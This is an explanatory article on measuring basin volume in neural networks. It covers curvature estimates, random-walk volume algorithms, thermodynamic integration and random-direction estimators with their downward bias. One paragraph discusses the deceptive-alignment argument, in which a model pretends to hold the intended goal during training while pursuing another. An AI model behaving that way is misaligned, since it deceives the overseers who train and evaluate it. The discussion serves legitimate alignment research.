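# Measuring the volume of low-loss regions around trained neural networks, and the chance of drawing such a network at random

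## What basin volume means and why it is measured

Basin volume measures how far a neural network's weights can move before the network starts to behave differently. Researchers estimate it partly because networks with larger basins seem to do better on new data. They also estimate it because, if training picks among solutions according to the volume each one fills, volumes predict what kind of network training will produce. The term covers at least three quantities, which can differ by enormous factors.

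### A small network as the example

The smallest network that Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* reads images of handwritten digits and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. It has 4,810 parameters, which is the count for 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and ten outputs (4,736 weights and 74 biases). Listed in a fixed order, these 4,810 numbers are the coordinates of a single point in parameter space, the space of all such points.

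Every point has a training loss, which is the average loss over all training images. For one image, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right digit, so it is 0.11 if that probability is 90 percent and 2.3 if it is 10 percent. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which starts at a random point and takes many small steps in a direction that lowers the loss. A common variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the slope of the loss at each step from a small random batch of images. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss. Test performance is how well the network does on images not used in training.

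A single point has no volume, so measuring a region around a minimum requires defining where the region ends. One way is to choose a cutoff, such as 0.05, and include every parameter setting whose training loss stays below it.

Two networks can have the same loss and make different mistakes, so loss is a loose test of whether they behave alike. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which compares two sets of output probabilities. If the original network gives digit *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the altered one gives it *q*ᵢ, the divergence for that image is the sum of *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) over the ten digits. They average this over many images and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. For example, suppose the original network assigns an image a 90 percent probability of being a 3 and a 10 percent probability of being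 an 8. If the altered network assigns 85 and 15 percent, the divergence is 0.011 nats. A network with this divergence on every image would fall just outside the region. Calculating the divergence requires no correct labels, and it is zero at the original network whether or not that network is at a minimum of the loss.

### Why many settings fit the same data

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose worked, calls the weights "very much non-identifiable" from the function in a blog post. For example, swapping two hidden units in the digit network, along with all their connections, moves the network to a different point in parameter space but leaves every output unchanged.

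There are also different functions that agree on the training data, and these are the ones that matter for performance on new data. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) took five noisy points from the curve *y* = *x*³ − 3*x*² − *x* + 1 and fitted them with networks of various depths, without any penalty for complicated solutions. Even a 12-layer network with about 18,000 parameters learned a simple curve. They then deliberately constructed a network that fits the same five points with a far more complicated curve, which shows that a bad solution exists even though ordinary training doesn't find it.

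Image classifiers have such solutions too. Slides for the talk *Loss landscape is all you need* (Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues) describe a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters and at most 32 training images. It can classify all of its training images correctly and get 10,000 test images wrong. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls this underspecification, meaning that the training data leave open a large set of low-loss settings, some of which solve the problem in qualitatively different ways. Low training loss therefore cannot explain why trained networks usually do well on new data. Something else has to favor the good settings. The usual candidate is a bias in gradient descent, and the rival candidate is volume.

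### Three quantities that share a name

*Local volume* is the size of a region around one trained network, the anchor. Scherlis and Belrose follow every straight line out from the anchor and keep the points up to where the loss or KL divergence first reaches the cutoff. These points form a star domain, meaning that the straight line from the anchor to any point in the region stays inside the region. Its size can be measured as ordinary volume or as the probability that a random initialization (the draw of weights from which training starts) lands inside it, which is the chance of drawing that network at random. The straight-line rule excludes low-loss points that can't be reached from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the cutoff, but it does specify which points belong to the region. Scherlis and Belrose point out that an earlier definition by Huang and colleagues (2020), which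 covered points "in a neighborhood of the minimizer" with loss below a cutoff, didn't define the neighborhood.

The *total volume* of a behavior is the volume of all the parameter settings that produce it, wherever they lie. Chris Mingard's research on which functions fill parameter space concerns this quantity. According to *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a post explaining that research, its main claim is that simple functions take up most of the parameter space in neural networks, but not in polynomials, for example. The post describes the evidence as suggestive but not decisive.

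The *basin of attraction* of a minimum, for a given training method, is the set of starting points from which training leads to that minimum. Most of these points may have a high loss. The basin of attraction differs from the low-loss region around the minimum as a watershed differs from its lake. A small low-loss region can have a large basin of attraction, and changing the optimizer can change the basin without changing the region. Scherlis and Belrose reserve the word "basin" for the basin of attraction in one footnote, but elsewhere in the literature, and sometimes in their own paper, it means the low-loss region.

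Two behaviors can rank in opposite orders by local and total volume. Suppose behavior A fills one region of size 1,000, while behavior B fills a million separate regions of size 1 each. Someone who trains one network of each kind and measures the region around it will find a thousand times more volume for A, but settings drawn at random will produce B a thousand times as often as A.

Networks ordinarily have this many separate copies. The 64 hidden units of the digit network can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and each order gives a different point with the same outputs. Points between two such copies mix the weights of unrelated units, so the networks there generally compute something else. Reordering alone rarely changes a comparison between behaviors, because it multiplies the volume of nearly every behavior of the same network by the same factor. A comparison can be wrong when one behavior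 has copies that the other lacks, such as copies that compute the same answers by a second internal method, and a measurement around one anchor cannot detect them.

### The volume hypothesis and where it came from

The volume hypothesis says that, among the settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data fill far more of the parameter space than those that do badly. Training then finds good networks mainly because there is more room for them, and the particular way in which gradient descent moves matters less. (Stronger versions have training sample exactly in proportion to volume; weaker ones ask only for rough fairness between regions.)

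The idea goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. They described a flat minimum as a large region where "each weight vector from that region leads to similar small error" (quoted in Scherlis and Belrose). Their claim is plausible because specifying a large region takes less information than specifying a small one. A network in a large region so has a shorter description, and a network that fits the data with a short description is less likely to have memorized accidental patterns. Scherlis and Belrose therefore interpret the negative logarithm of local volume as a measure of the network's information content.

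Wu and colleagues extended a claim about single minima to a comparison between good and bad minima. They first checked how much the noise in SGD contributes. On one digit-recognition network, test accuracy was 98.5 percent with small random batches and 97.8 percent with exact gradients, a real difference but tiny compared with the gap between a good solution and a random guess. They then trained each of two image networks six times from each of four kinds of random starting point, and all 48 runs ended in good solutions. They concluded that the basins of attraction of bad minima have negligible volume compared with those of good minima.

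That conclusion is weaker than it looks. For plain gradient descent, the chance of ending at a minimum equals the chance of starting in its basin of attraction, so saying that good basins dominate comes close to restating that the runs went well. Even if bad basins held a few percent of the starting points, 48 good runs out of 48 would be unsurprising. The substantive part of their proposal is the next step, which uses the curvature at the bottom of a basin to judge the size of the whole basin of attraction. That inference could fail.

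Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis under that name in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* and tested it without gradient descent. One of their methods, guess and check, draws random network weights until a draw fits the training data. With very small training sets, the resulting networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. This is evidence about the total volume of all the regions that produce the same behavior, since a random draw can land in any of them.

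By then the name "volume hypothesis" covered several claims. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define it by how much of the zero-training-error space has low error on new data, and note that Scherlis and Belrose look instead at the volume of regions with low training error. Pakman et al.'s more basic objection is that whether a network "generalizes well" depends on which new data it is tested on, so volume as a foundational explanation is "either tautological or ill-defined". They would start from the fact that networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions, and treat large volumes for good solutions as a consequence.

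The complaint is fair if volume is meant as a final explanation, but the hypothesis isn't empty, because it can turn out false for a given network, task and set of test data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a standard simplified model of a network, the hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width. The hypothesis also has to explain why networks trained on little data generalize less well. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), it implies that the solutions found with a small dataset have the largest volume in that dataset's loss landscape, and that adding data changes which solutions are large.

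### Why volume matters for learned objectives

Some trained systems may choose their outputs by searching for whatever best serves an objective of their own. This objective may differ from the one used in training, because the two only have to agree on the training data (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple case, a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese on a grid. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in every training episode, seeking cheese and seeking the corner earn the same reward. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, mice trained this way headed for the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

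The volume argument generalizes from such cases. Suppose several objectives would all produce good behavior in training, but some correspond to larger sets of parameter settings than others. If training lands on low-loss settings roughly in proportion to their volume, it will probably land on the objective with the most parameter space, whether or not the designers wanted that one. Evan Hubinger makes a related argument in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Very few models have exactly the intended goal, whereas a model that only pretends to have it during training could have almost any long-term goal, so there are more models of the second kind. But a count of goals is not a volume, since one goal can fill more space than a thousand others together. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a concern closer to volume. They suggest that when training data are limited, training could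 favor a simple, unintended solution in a broad region over a complicated, intended one, even if the simple solution has a somewhat higher loss. Either way, the argument depends on which objective fills more space and on whether training follows volume.

### Why the numbers are logarithms

In a space with *n* dimensions, volume grows with the *n*th power of the radius. Widening a region by 1 percent in every direction therefore multiplies its volume by 1.01ⁿ. Since the base-ten logarithm of 1.01 is about 0.0043, the volume grows by 21 orders of magnitude for the digit network and by about 4,300 for a network with a million parameters. Researchers report the exponent because ordinary notation is impractical for numbers on this scale.

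Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the chance of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of a trained language model, Pythia 31M, from that model's initialization distribution as one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Because the model has roughly 31 million parameters, a 1 percent change in the region's radius shifts that exponent by about 134,000, or 0.04 percent. Counting all 10⁸⁹ orderings of the digit network's hidden units likewise adds only 89 to an exponent, as much as increasing the radius of its region by 4.4 percent.

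Logarithms make the numbers manageable, but they also make large differences look small. Two networks whose exponents differ by 0.04 percent would nearly overlap on a graph, although one is 10^134,000 times as likely to come up in a random draw. Only this ratio matters for a volume argument. A 1 percent error in Pythia's exponent would amount to 3.6 million orders of magnitude, so a comparison between two networks is reliable only if the gap between them is larger than that, or if the two errors are nearly equal.

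## Volume from curvature, convex bodies and random walks

The quickest way to estimate the size of a low-loss region is to treat the loss around the anchor as a quadratic bowl. The shape of the bowl comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. Its eigenvectors point along the axes of the bowl, and its eigenvalues λᵢ give the curvature along each axis. If the anchor is a minimum with zero loss, moving a distance *x* along axis *i* raises the loss to ½λᵢ*x*², which reaches the cutoff *T* at *x* = √(2*T*/λᵢ). The region is then an ellipsoid with these distances as its semi-axes. Its volume is their product times *B*ₙ, the volume of the unit ball in *n* dimensions:

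*V* = *B*ₙ (2*T*)^(*n*/2) / √(λ₁λ₂⋯λₙ)

Suppose a network has two weights, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and the cutoff is 0.1. The semi-axes are √0.2 ≈ 0.447 and √20 ≈ 4.47. The unit ball in two dimensions is a disc of area π, so the region has an area of π × 0.447 × 4.47 ≈ 6.28.

Because the formula uses the product of the eigenvalues, small ones matter as much as large ones. If the second eigenvalue falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the area grows tenfold, to 62.8, but the sum of the eigenvalues falls only from 1.01 to 1.0001. Many published measures of flatness track the sum, which is much easier to estimate, so they barely change with the curvature in the directions where the region extends furthest.

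### Flat directions

The formula breaks down when an eigenvalue is zero, because it divides by zero. The resulting infinite volume is correct for a bowl that is perfectly flat in one direction, since the region is an endless trough. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, describe such a case in small networks that predict which of four stable shapes a cluster of three atoms will settle into. Each network turns four outputs into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the outputs, so adding the same number to all four output biases doesn't change the probabilities. Molecules have zero eigenvalues too, but these commonly come from moving or rotating the whole molecule, directions that physicists know exactly and can remove. In a typical neural network, most eigenvalues are close to zero.

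Leaving out the flat directions and multiplying the remaining semi-axes gives a finite number, but not a volume. If two regions have different numbers of flat directions, their results can't be compared, just as a length can't be compared with an area.

A better fix is to add a constant *a* to every eigenvalue. Training with a penalty on large weights already does this, because a penalty of ½*a* times the sum of the squared weights raises the curvature by *a* in every direction. Ballard and colleagues point out that the zero eigenvalue in their networks disappears if the penalty also covers the biases. Without a penalty, one can weight volume by the initialization distribution, so that points far outside it contribute almost nothing. If that distribution is Gaussian, it limits the volume along flat directions in much the same way as a penalty.

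Either way, the size of the region depends on the constant *a*. With a cutoff of 0.1, a flat direction has a semi-axis of 4.47 if *a* is 0.01 and 44.7 if *a* is 0.0001. For a network with a million flat directions, reducing *a* from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore multiplies the volume by 10^1,000,000. This factor cancels out when the two networks being compared have the same number of flat directions, but otherwise the choice of *a* can determine which has the larger volume.

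Nearly flat directions also cause problems. In the three-atom example, the smallest network had three hidden units and 162 minima, one of which had an exceptionally small eigenvalue and therefore a very large apparent volume. Ballard and colleagues note that the quadratic approximation breaks down at that minimum.

### What curvature at one point misses

The Hessian describes the loss only very close to the anchor, while the edge of the region may be far away. A comment on the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* illustrates this with a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*^(2*k*). For every *k* above 1, the second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the Hessian is the same. But with a loss cutoff of 0.0001, the region extends 0.1 on each side when *k* is 2 and 0.22 when *k* is 3.

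The post's author has a different objection, based on splitting the Hessian into two terms. One combines the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights with the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. The other combines the slope of the loss with the second derivatives of the outputs. The author thinks that the sensitivities are what matters for generalization and that the derivatives of the loss mostly reflect how far the outputs are from the labels, so one might as well study the sensitivities directly. This is a reason to doubt that the Hessian explains generalization, though the author calls parts of the argument speculative. The comment's objection is more serious for measuring volume.

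An experiment on the 4,810-parameter digit network suggests that the problem is practical too. Scherlis and Belrose used the full Hessian of the KL divergence to guess which directions were long and sample those more often. The resulting volume estimate was about the same as with no guidance, but using only the Hessian's diagonal improved the estimate a great deal. They suspect that the flattest directions at the anchor are slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region, but they couldn't explain why the diagonal did so much better.

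Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with minima of this kind, avoids the quadratic assumption. In this theory, the volume *V*(*c*) of the region with loss less than *c* above the minimum shrinks roughly as *c*^λ when *c* becomes small, where λ is a number called the minimum's learning coefficient. If no eigenvalue is zero, λ equals *n*/2, in agreement with the factor (2*T*)^(*n*/2) in the ellipsoid formula. For the loss *w*^(2*k*) it is 1/(2*k*), so flatter minima have smaller coefficients. But the volume also depends on the constant in front of *c*^λ. A bowl with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 has the same λ = 1 as a bowl with both eigenvalues equal to 1, yet its region is ten times larger at every cutoff. The law also describes only the limit of small *c*, so a smaller λ doesn't guarantee a larger volume at the cutoff of interest. Scherlis and Belrose wanted to compare unrelated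 networks at realistic cutoffs, so they set out to estimate *V*(*c*) itself.

### Convex bodies

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. There are algorithms that provably estimate the volume of a convex region using only a membership test, which checks whether a given point lies inside. For a low-loss region, each membership test requires calculating the loss once.

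Scattering random points in a box and counting how many land inside the body doesn't work in high dimensions. Even in 20 dimensions, a ball fills only about one part in 40 million of the smallest cube around it. Methods without randomness also do badly if they run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the dimension *n*. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports a theorem that any such method that calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the volume will overestimate the volume of some bodies by a factor of more than *n*^(*cn*), where *c* is a positive constant.

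Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a way around this around 1990, using random walks. Their approach starts from a small ball inside the body, whose volume is known. The ball then grows in stages, and at each stage the algorithm considers only the part of the ball that lies inside the body. This gives a nested sequence of bodies *K*₀, *K*₁, …, *K*ₘ, from the small ball to the whole body. If the volume of the ball doubles at each stage, each body is at most twice as large as the one before. A random walk inside *K*₁ produces points spread almost evenly over it, and the fraction of them that fall in *K*₀ estimates the ratio of the two volumes. After repeating this for every stage, the algorithm multiplies the ratios:

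vol(*K*ₘ) = vol(*K*₀) × [vol(*K*₁)/vol(*K*₀)] × … × [vol(*K*ₘ)/vol(*K*ₘ₋₁)]

A hundred stages can cover a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, although each stage estimates only a fraction between one half and one. If the ball's radius has to grow tenfold, the method needs about 3.3*n* stages, or about 16,000 for a body with as many dimensions as the digit network.

Eldan (2009) proved in *A Polynomial Number of Random Points does not Determine the Volume* that no algorithm can reliably estimate the volume of a convex body, even to within a constant factor, from a polynomial number of random points in it. So even if a random walk explored a low-loss region perfectly, we would still have to compare the region with something of known size to estimate its volume.

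Convexity keeps the walk from getting stuck. A walk in an hourglass-shaped body could stay in one half for a very long time, but a convex body has no such bottleneck once it has been stretched to be about equally wide in every direction. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) proves the sharpest version of this, that any surface cutting such a body in two has an area of at least a constant times the volume of the smaller piece, with the same constant in every dimension.

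The first algorithm needed about *n*²³ membership tests, according to *Dispersion of Mass and the Complexity of Randomized Geometric Algorithms*. Later researchers reduced the exponent to 16, 10, 8, 7 and 5. László Lovász and Santosh Vempala then reduced it to 4 by replacing the nested bodies with a weighting of the points that gradually evens out until every point in the body counts equally. A later variant, Gaussian cooling, starts with a narrow bell curve around a point inside the body and widens it step by step. Liu, Stepin and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding*, use it to find coordinates in which the body is about equally wide in every direction, since walks in long, thin bodies are slow. Combined with an existing volume algorithm, this reduces the number of tests to about *n*³ for any convex body, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the relative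 error quadruples the number of tests. Any algorithm needs at least about *n*² tests.

For the digit network, *n*³ is about 10¹¹, and for the language model Pythia 31M it is about 3 × 10²². Each test requires running the network on the whole dataset used to calculate its loss. Even if low-loss regions were convex, these algorithms would need an infeasible amount of computation for the language model and a very large amount for the digit network.

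### A region that is not convex

Low-loss regions are not convex even for tiny networks. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight *x* and then by a weight *y*, and that should return its input unchanged. For an input of 1, the squared error is (*xy* − 1)². The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.56 and the loss is 0.32, well above a cutoff of 0.1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is 1. The region below the cutoff consists of two separate curved strips.

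Each strip gets thinner further out but never ends. The part between *x* = 1 and *x* = 10 has the same area as the part between *x* = 10 and *x* = 100, so the total area is infinite. A penalty on large weights makes the area finite. But a formula in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) for a matrix version of this network implies that the total grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero.

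A walker that takes small steps can't get from one strip to the other, and it needs a long time to travel along either of them. Restricting the measurement to the star domain around one anchor removes the second strip, and doubling the volume of a ball centered on the anchor still at most doubles the volume of the star domain inside it. But the guarantee that the walk spreads out quickly relies on convexity, and a star domain need not be convex.

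### Thermodynamic integration

Physicists have measured the volumes of non-convex regions without such a guarantee. Daan Frenkel and co-workers did this for packings of soft spheres. Spheres that always move to lower their energy end up in a jammed packing. All the starting arrangements that lead to the same packing form its basin of attraction. Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, measured the volumes of individual basins with a method based on free energy. They tested it on systems small enough to find every basin by brute force.

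*Turning intractable counting into sampling* (2015) explains how the method works for packings in three dimensions. A random walker explores the basin while a spring pulls it toward the minimum. If the spring has strength *k*, the walker visits points at distance *r* from the minimum in proportion to exp(−½*kr*²), but never steps outside the basin. Let *Z*(*k*) be the integral of this weight over the basin. Without a spring the weight is 1 everywhere, so *Z*(0) is the volume. With a very strong spring, of strength *K*, the walker stays so close to the minimum that the edge makes no difference, and *Z*(*K*) is the ordinary Gaussian integral (2π/*K*)^(*n*/2). To connect the two, the physicists run walks at many strengths in between and record the average squared distance ⟨*r*²⟩ from the minimum. Since ln *Z* falls at a rate of ½⟨*r*²⟩ as the spring gets stronger, the volume follows from

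ln *V* = (*n*/2) ln(2π/*K*) + ½ ∫ ⟨*r*²⟩ d*k*, with *k* running from 0 to *K*.

In physics, −ln *Z* is a free energy, so the method adds free-energy differences, whereas the convex-body algorithms multiply ratios. Weakening the spring corresponds to widening the bell curve in Gaussian cooling.

Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, developed a variant that also allows springs that push the walker outward. It compares all the walks with a ball of known volume inside the basin and estimates the statistical error, provided that neighboring walks overlap enough. They applied it to packings of 32 particles, whose basins they compared with a cube in 93 dimensions. The results agreed closely with thermodynamic integration. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because both methods rely on walks and would give the same wrong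 answer if their walks missed the same part of a basin. The paper also showed that simple sampling fails because, in disordered packings, most of the basin's volume lies at distances where only about one direction in 10³⁰ is still inside the basin.

Most of the computation goes into testing whether each step has left the basin, which requires minimizing the energy fully and checking which packing results. For the basin of attraction of a neural network, the equivalent would be a complete training run at every step. Testing whether a step has left a low-loss region takes much less computation, since one calculation of the loss is enough, but a network has thousands or millions of dimensions rather than 93.

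### Attempts on neural networks

Ballard and colleagues called extending these methods to machine learning an "exciting prospect" in 2017, and Scherlis and Belrose still listed it as future work in 2025. They suggest using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent. If it runs for long enough, how often it visits each parameter setting depends on the setting's loss and the initialization distribution. But Scherlis and Belrose consider the time needed to cover the whole space unrealistic for deep networks. Such a walk also doesn't give a volume by itself. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that the number of samples needed to estimate entropy accurately, which is roughly the logarithm of the volume a walk covers, generally grows exponentially with the number of weights. Thermodynamic integration over a series of noisy walks could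 avoid this. Scherlis and Belrose hoped to use it as a slow but accurate check on their own estimator, which measures the distance to the edge of the low-loss region in random directions. No such calculation for a neural network seems to have been published.

Related methods have worked on small networks. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) used nested sampling on networks with up to 156 parameters that predict house prices in Boston. Nested sampling starts with random draws from the prior, a distribution over weights chosen in advance. It repeatedly discards the draw that fits the data worst and replaces it with a better one. Each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the prior by a roughly known factor, so the method can estimate what share of the prior fits the data at least as well as the discarded draw. The paper used this to calculate the evidence, the average fit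 to the data over the whole prior. The evidence is closer to a total volume than to the volume around one trained network.

Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, came closest to measuring a local volume, for networks with 2,545 and 2,461 parameters. They weighted every point at a fixed distance from a trained network by exp(−100 × loss), where the loss includes a small penalty on large network weights. Most points drawn uniformly at that distance would have negligible weight, so they started with 512 points and strengthened the weighting in small steps. After each step, they replaced points that had lost most of their weight with copies of points that had more, then moved every point a little. The estimate is again a product of ratios, one for each step. They did this twice for each distance and averaged the results.

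The method's estimates for a single-layer network approached the theoretical prediction as the network grew from 40 to 320 weights. But that test used 32,768 points at each distance, so it gives little evidence of how accurate two sets of 512 points are for a network with eight times as many weights.

They report the change in the weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, relative to a point very close to the anchor. This is also not the volume of a low-loss region, and it has no sharp cutoff. In their hardest artificial task, at the largest distance they compared, the points that counted classified only 60 percent of the training data correctly.

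Bae and Jeong's measurements do bear on the ellipsoid formula. If the Hessian at the anchor described the loss everywhere, the rate at which the weighted average falls, divided by the distance, would stay constant or decline farther from the anchor. They found that this ratio first rises and then declines. The rise was sharper and closer to the anchor when the labels of neighboring data points were more mixed. So for these networks, no fixed set of eigenvalues can reproduce how the region narrows with distance.

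## Volume from the distance to the edge in random directions

Another way to measure a low-loss region is to move away from the anchor in a random direction, record how far the cost stays below the cutoff, and repeat for many directions. This method doesn't require the loss to be quadratic. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) used it on neural networks in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, and Scherlis and Belrose later improved it. It is fast enough for language models, but its estimates are almost always too small, and for large networks the error can be millions of orders of magnitude.

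### From distances to a volume

The basic version has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction *u*, with every direction equally likely. One way is to draw a number from a bell curve for each weight and then scale the whole list to length 1.
2. Find the radius *r*, the distance from the anchor to the edge of the region in that direction. Start with one distance where the cost is below the cutoff and one where it is above. Test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the crossing, and continue until the interval is short enough. This is a binary search.
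3. Raise *r* to the power *n*, the number of parameters.
4. Average *r*ⁿ over many directions and multiply by *B*ₙ, the volume of the unit ball.

The power *n* is needed because a narrow cone that starts at the anchor and ends at distance *r* has *r*ⁿ times the volume of the same cone cut off at distance 1. The average of *r*ⁿ over all directions is therefore the volume of the region measured in unit balls. The formula also applies outside neural networks. *An algorithm for estimating volumes and other integrals in n dimensions* (2020) uses the same distances, which it calls extents, for bodies in general.

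For the two-weight ellipse from the previous section, with semi-axes of 0.447 and 4.47, the average of *r*² over all directions is exactly 2, and multiplying by π gives the correct area of 6.28. But in half of all directions *r*² is below 0.4, which corresponds to an area of less than 1.25. The directions close to the long axis, where *r*² is much larger, raise the average to 2. With two weights, a few dozen random directions will include some of these.

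Errors in the radius matter because they are also raised to the *n*th power. A binary search can keep them small, since 20 tests shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. EleutherAI's *Tyche*, the software that accompanies Scherlis and Belrose's paper, is designed to find a radius where the KL divergence is within 10 percent of the cutoff. For the language model Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume grows roughly as the cutoff to the power *n*/2, so a 10 percent error in the cutoff changes the volume by about 640,000 orders of magnitude, which is still less than 0.2 percent of the volume's exponent.

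For each volume measurement, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* used 500 directions and calculated the loss 50,000 times, or 100 times per direction. If those 100 distances are evenly spaced, neighboring ones differ by at least 1 percent of the radius. For its basic digit classifier, which has about 235,000 parameters, a 1 percent change in radius changes the volume by about 1,000 orders of magnitude. Some of its networks had identical measured volumes, which the paper attributes to insufficient resolution.

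Huang and colleagues measured the distance to the edge in 3,000 random directions around each network. Their project page, *Understanding generalization through visualization* (2019), gives a loss cutoff of 0.1 for networks that read house numbers. They used the method mainly to compare ordinary networks with poisoned ones, which they deliberately trained to misclassify other data, and found much smaller volumes around the poisoned networks.

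### What lies around a corner

The method measures the star domain around the anchor, because each search follows a straight line and stops at the edge. For example, a network with two weights *x* and *y* and loss (*xy* − 1)² has zero loss at both the anchor (1, 1) and the setting (10, 0.1), which lie in the same curved strip of low loss. But halfway along the straight line between them, at (5.5, 0.55), the loss is 4.1, far above a cutoff of 0.1. The line leaves the strip soon after the anchor, so the method doesn't count (10, 0.1).

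*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* derives an exact formula for the area that straight lines can reach in a strip of this shape. With a cutoff of 0.1, the reachable area is 1.34, between *x* = 0.21 and *x* = 3.3, while the whole strip has infinite area.

Scherlis and Belrose expect the straight-line rule to exclude less when the cost is the KL divergence from the anchor, because they think this stricter test gives a more compact region. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the rule excludes. Rescaling can also produce distant settings with the same outputs as the anchor, as in the two-weight example, and a KL cutoff doesn't remove those.

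A binary search can also overestimate the distance to the edge. If the loss rises above the cutoff and then drops below it again, the search may find a later crossing instead of the first. Checking more distances along the line makes this less likely but takes more computation.

### Why the estimate is almost always too small

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10. Its volume is the product of the semi-axes, or 10⁵⁰⁰ unit balls. For an ellipsoid with semi-axes *a*ᵢ, the radius in direction *u* satisfies

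1/*r*² = *u*₁²/*a*₁² + *u*₂²/*a*₂² + … + *u*ₙ²/*a*ₙ²

The squared components of *u* add up to 1. In a random direction, the short axes account for close to half of that total because there are so many of them. So 1/*r*² is about ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.505, which makes *r* about 1.41. Raising *r* to the power 1,000 gives about 10¹⁴⁸, which is 352 orders of magnitude too small.

In general, the typical *r*² is the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes, while the true volume depends on their geometric mean. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, and short axes affect it much more strongly. If the long axes in the example were infinitely long, the volume would be infinite, but the estimate from a typical sample would rise only from 10¹⁴⁸ to about 10¹⁵¹.

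Nearly all of the ellipsoid's volume lies in directions where the short axes account for about 1 percent of the squared length instead of half. The radius there is about 7, so *r*¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁸⁵⁰. The chance of drawing such a direction is roughly one in 10³⁵⁰, and multiplying *r*¹⁰⁰⁰ by that chance gives back the 10⁵⁰⁰.

An estimator can therefore be unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs is correct, and still almost always give an answer that is far too small. Here that average depends on runs so rare that nobody will ever see one.

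Drawing more directions barely helps. For this ellipsoid, averaging over ten directions typically gives about 10¹⁶², over 3,000 about 10¹⁸¹, and over a million about 10¹⁹⁴, which is still 306 orders of magnitude too small.

The average is usually close to the largest sample divided by the number of samples. Individual samples in the example have a standard deviation of 9.5 orders of magnitude, so the largest one often exceeds all the others combined. The largest sample also dominates in real networks. On the digit network, Scherlis and Belrose's estimate from 3,000 directions almost coincided with the largest sample on a logarithmic scale. For one image network, a single outlier determined the whole estimate. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* therefore approximates the logarithm of the volume as *n* times the logarithm of the largest radius. In that paper, using 500 directions instead of 50 gave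 larger volumes but the same trends.

### The Jensen gap

The average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, by Jensen's inequality. If the natural logarithm of the estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gap is σ²/2. A standard deviation of 10 gives a gap of 50, or about 22 orders of magnitude, and a standard deviation of 1,000 gives a gap of about 217,000 orders of magnitude.

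For an ellipsoid, σ² for a single direction is approximately

*n*²/(2(*n* + 2)) × (variance of the λᵢ)/(mean of the λᵢ)²

where λᵢ is 1/*a*ᵢ². (Scherlis and Belrose's appendix has *n*³ in place of *n*², but the steps leading up to the formula give *n*².) The gap is therefore largest when a few steep directions have much higher curvature than the rest, which is common in neural networks.

Adding σ²/2 to correct the estimate can fail badly, because a bell curve fitted to ordinary samples gives too little information about the rare directions that contain the volume. In the example, σ is about 21.9, so the correction would be 240 natural-log units, or 104 orders of magnitude, but the real gap is 352.

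The estimate can also be far too small when a region is equally wide along every axis, as a cube is. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) points out that most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube is far from its center, at about √(*n*/3) times half the length of a side. In 1,000 dimensions that is about 18 half-sides, whereas a line in a random direction typically leaves the cube after about 9. Random directions miss the corners, where most of the volume is, so the volume estimated from a typical direction is 217 orders of magnitude too small.

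### Sampling long directions more often

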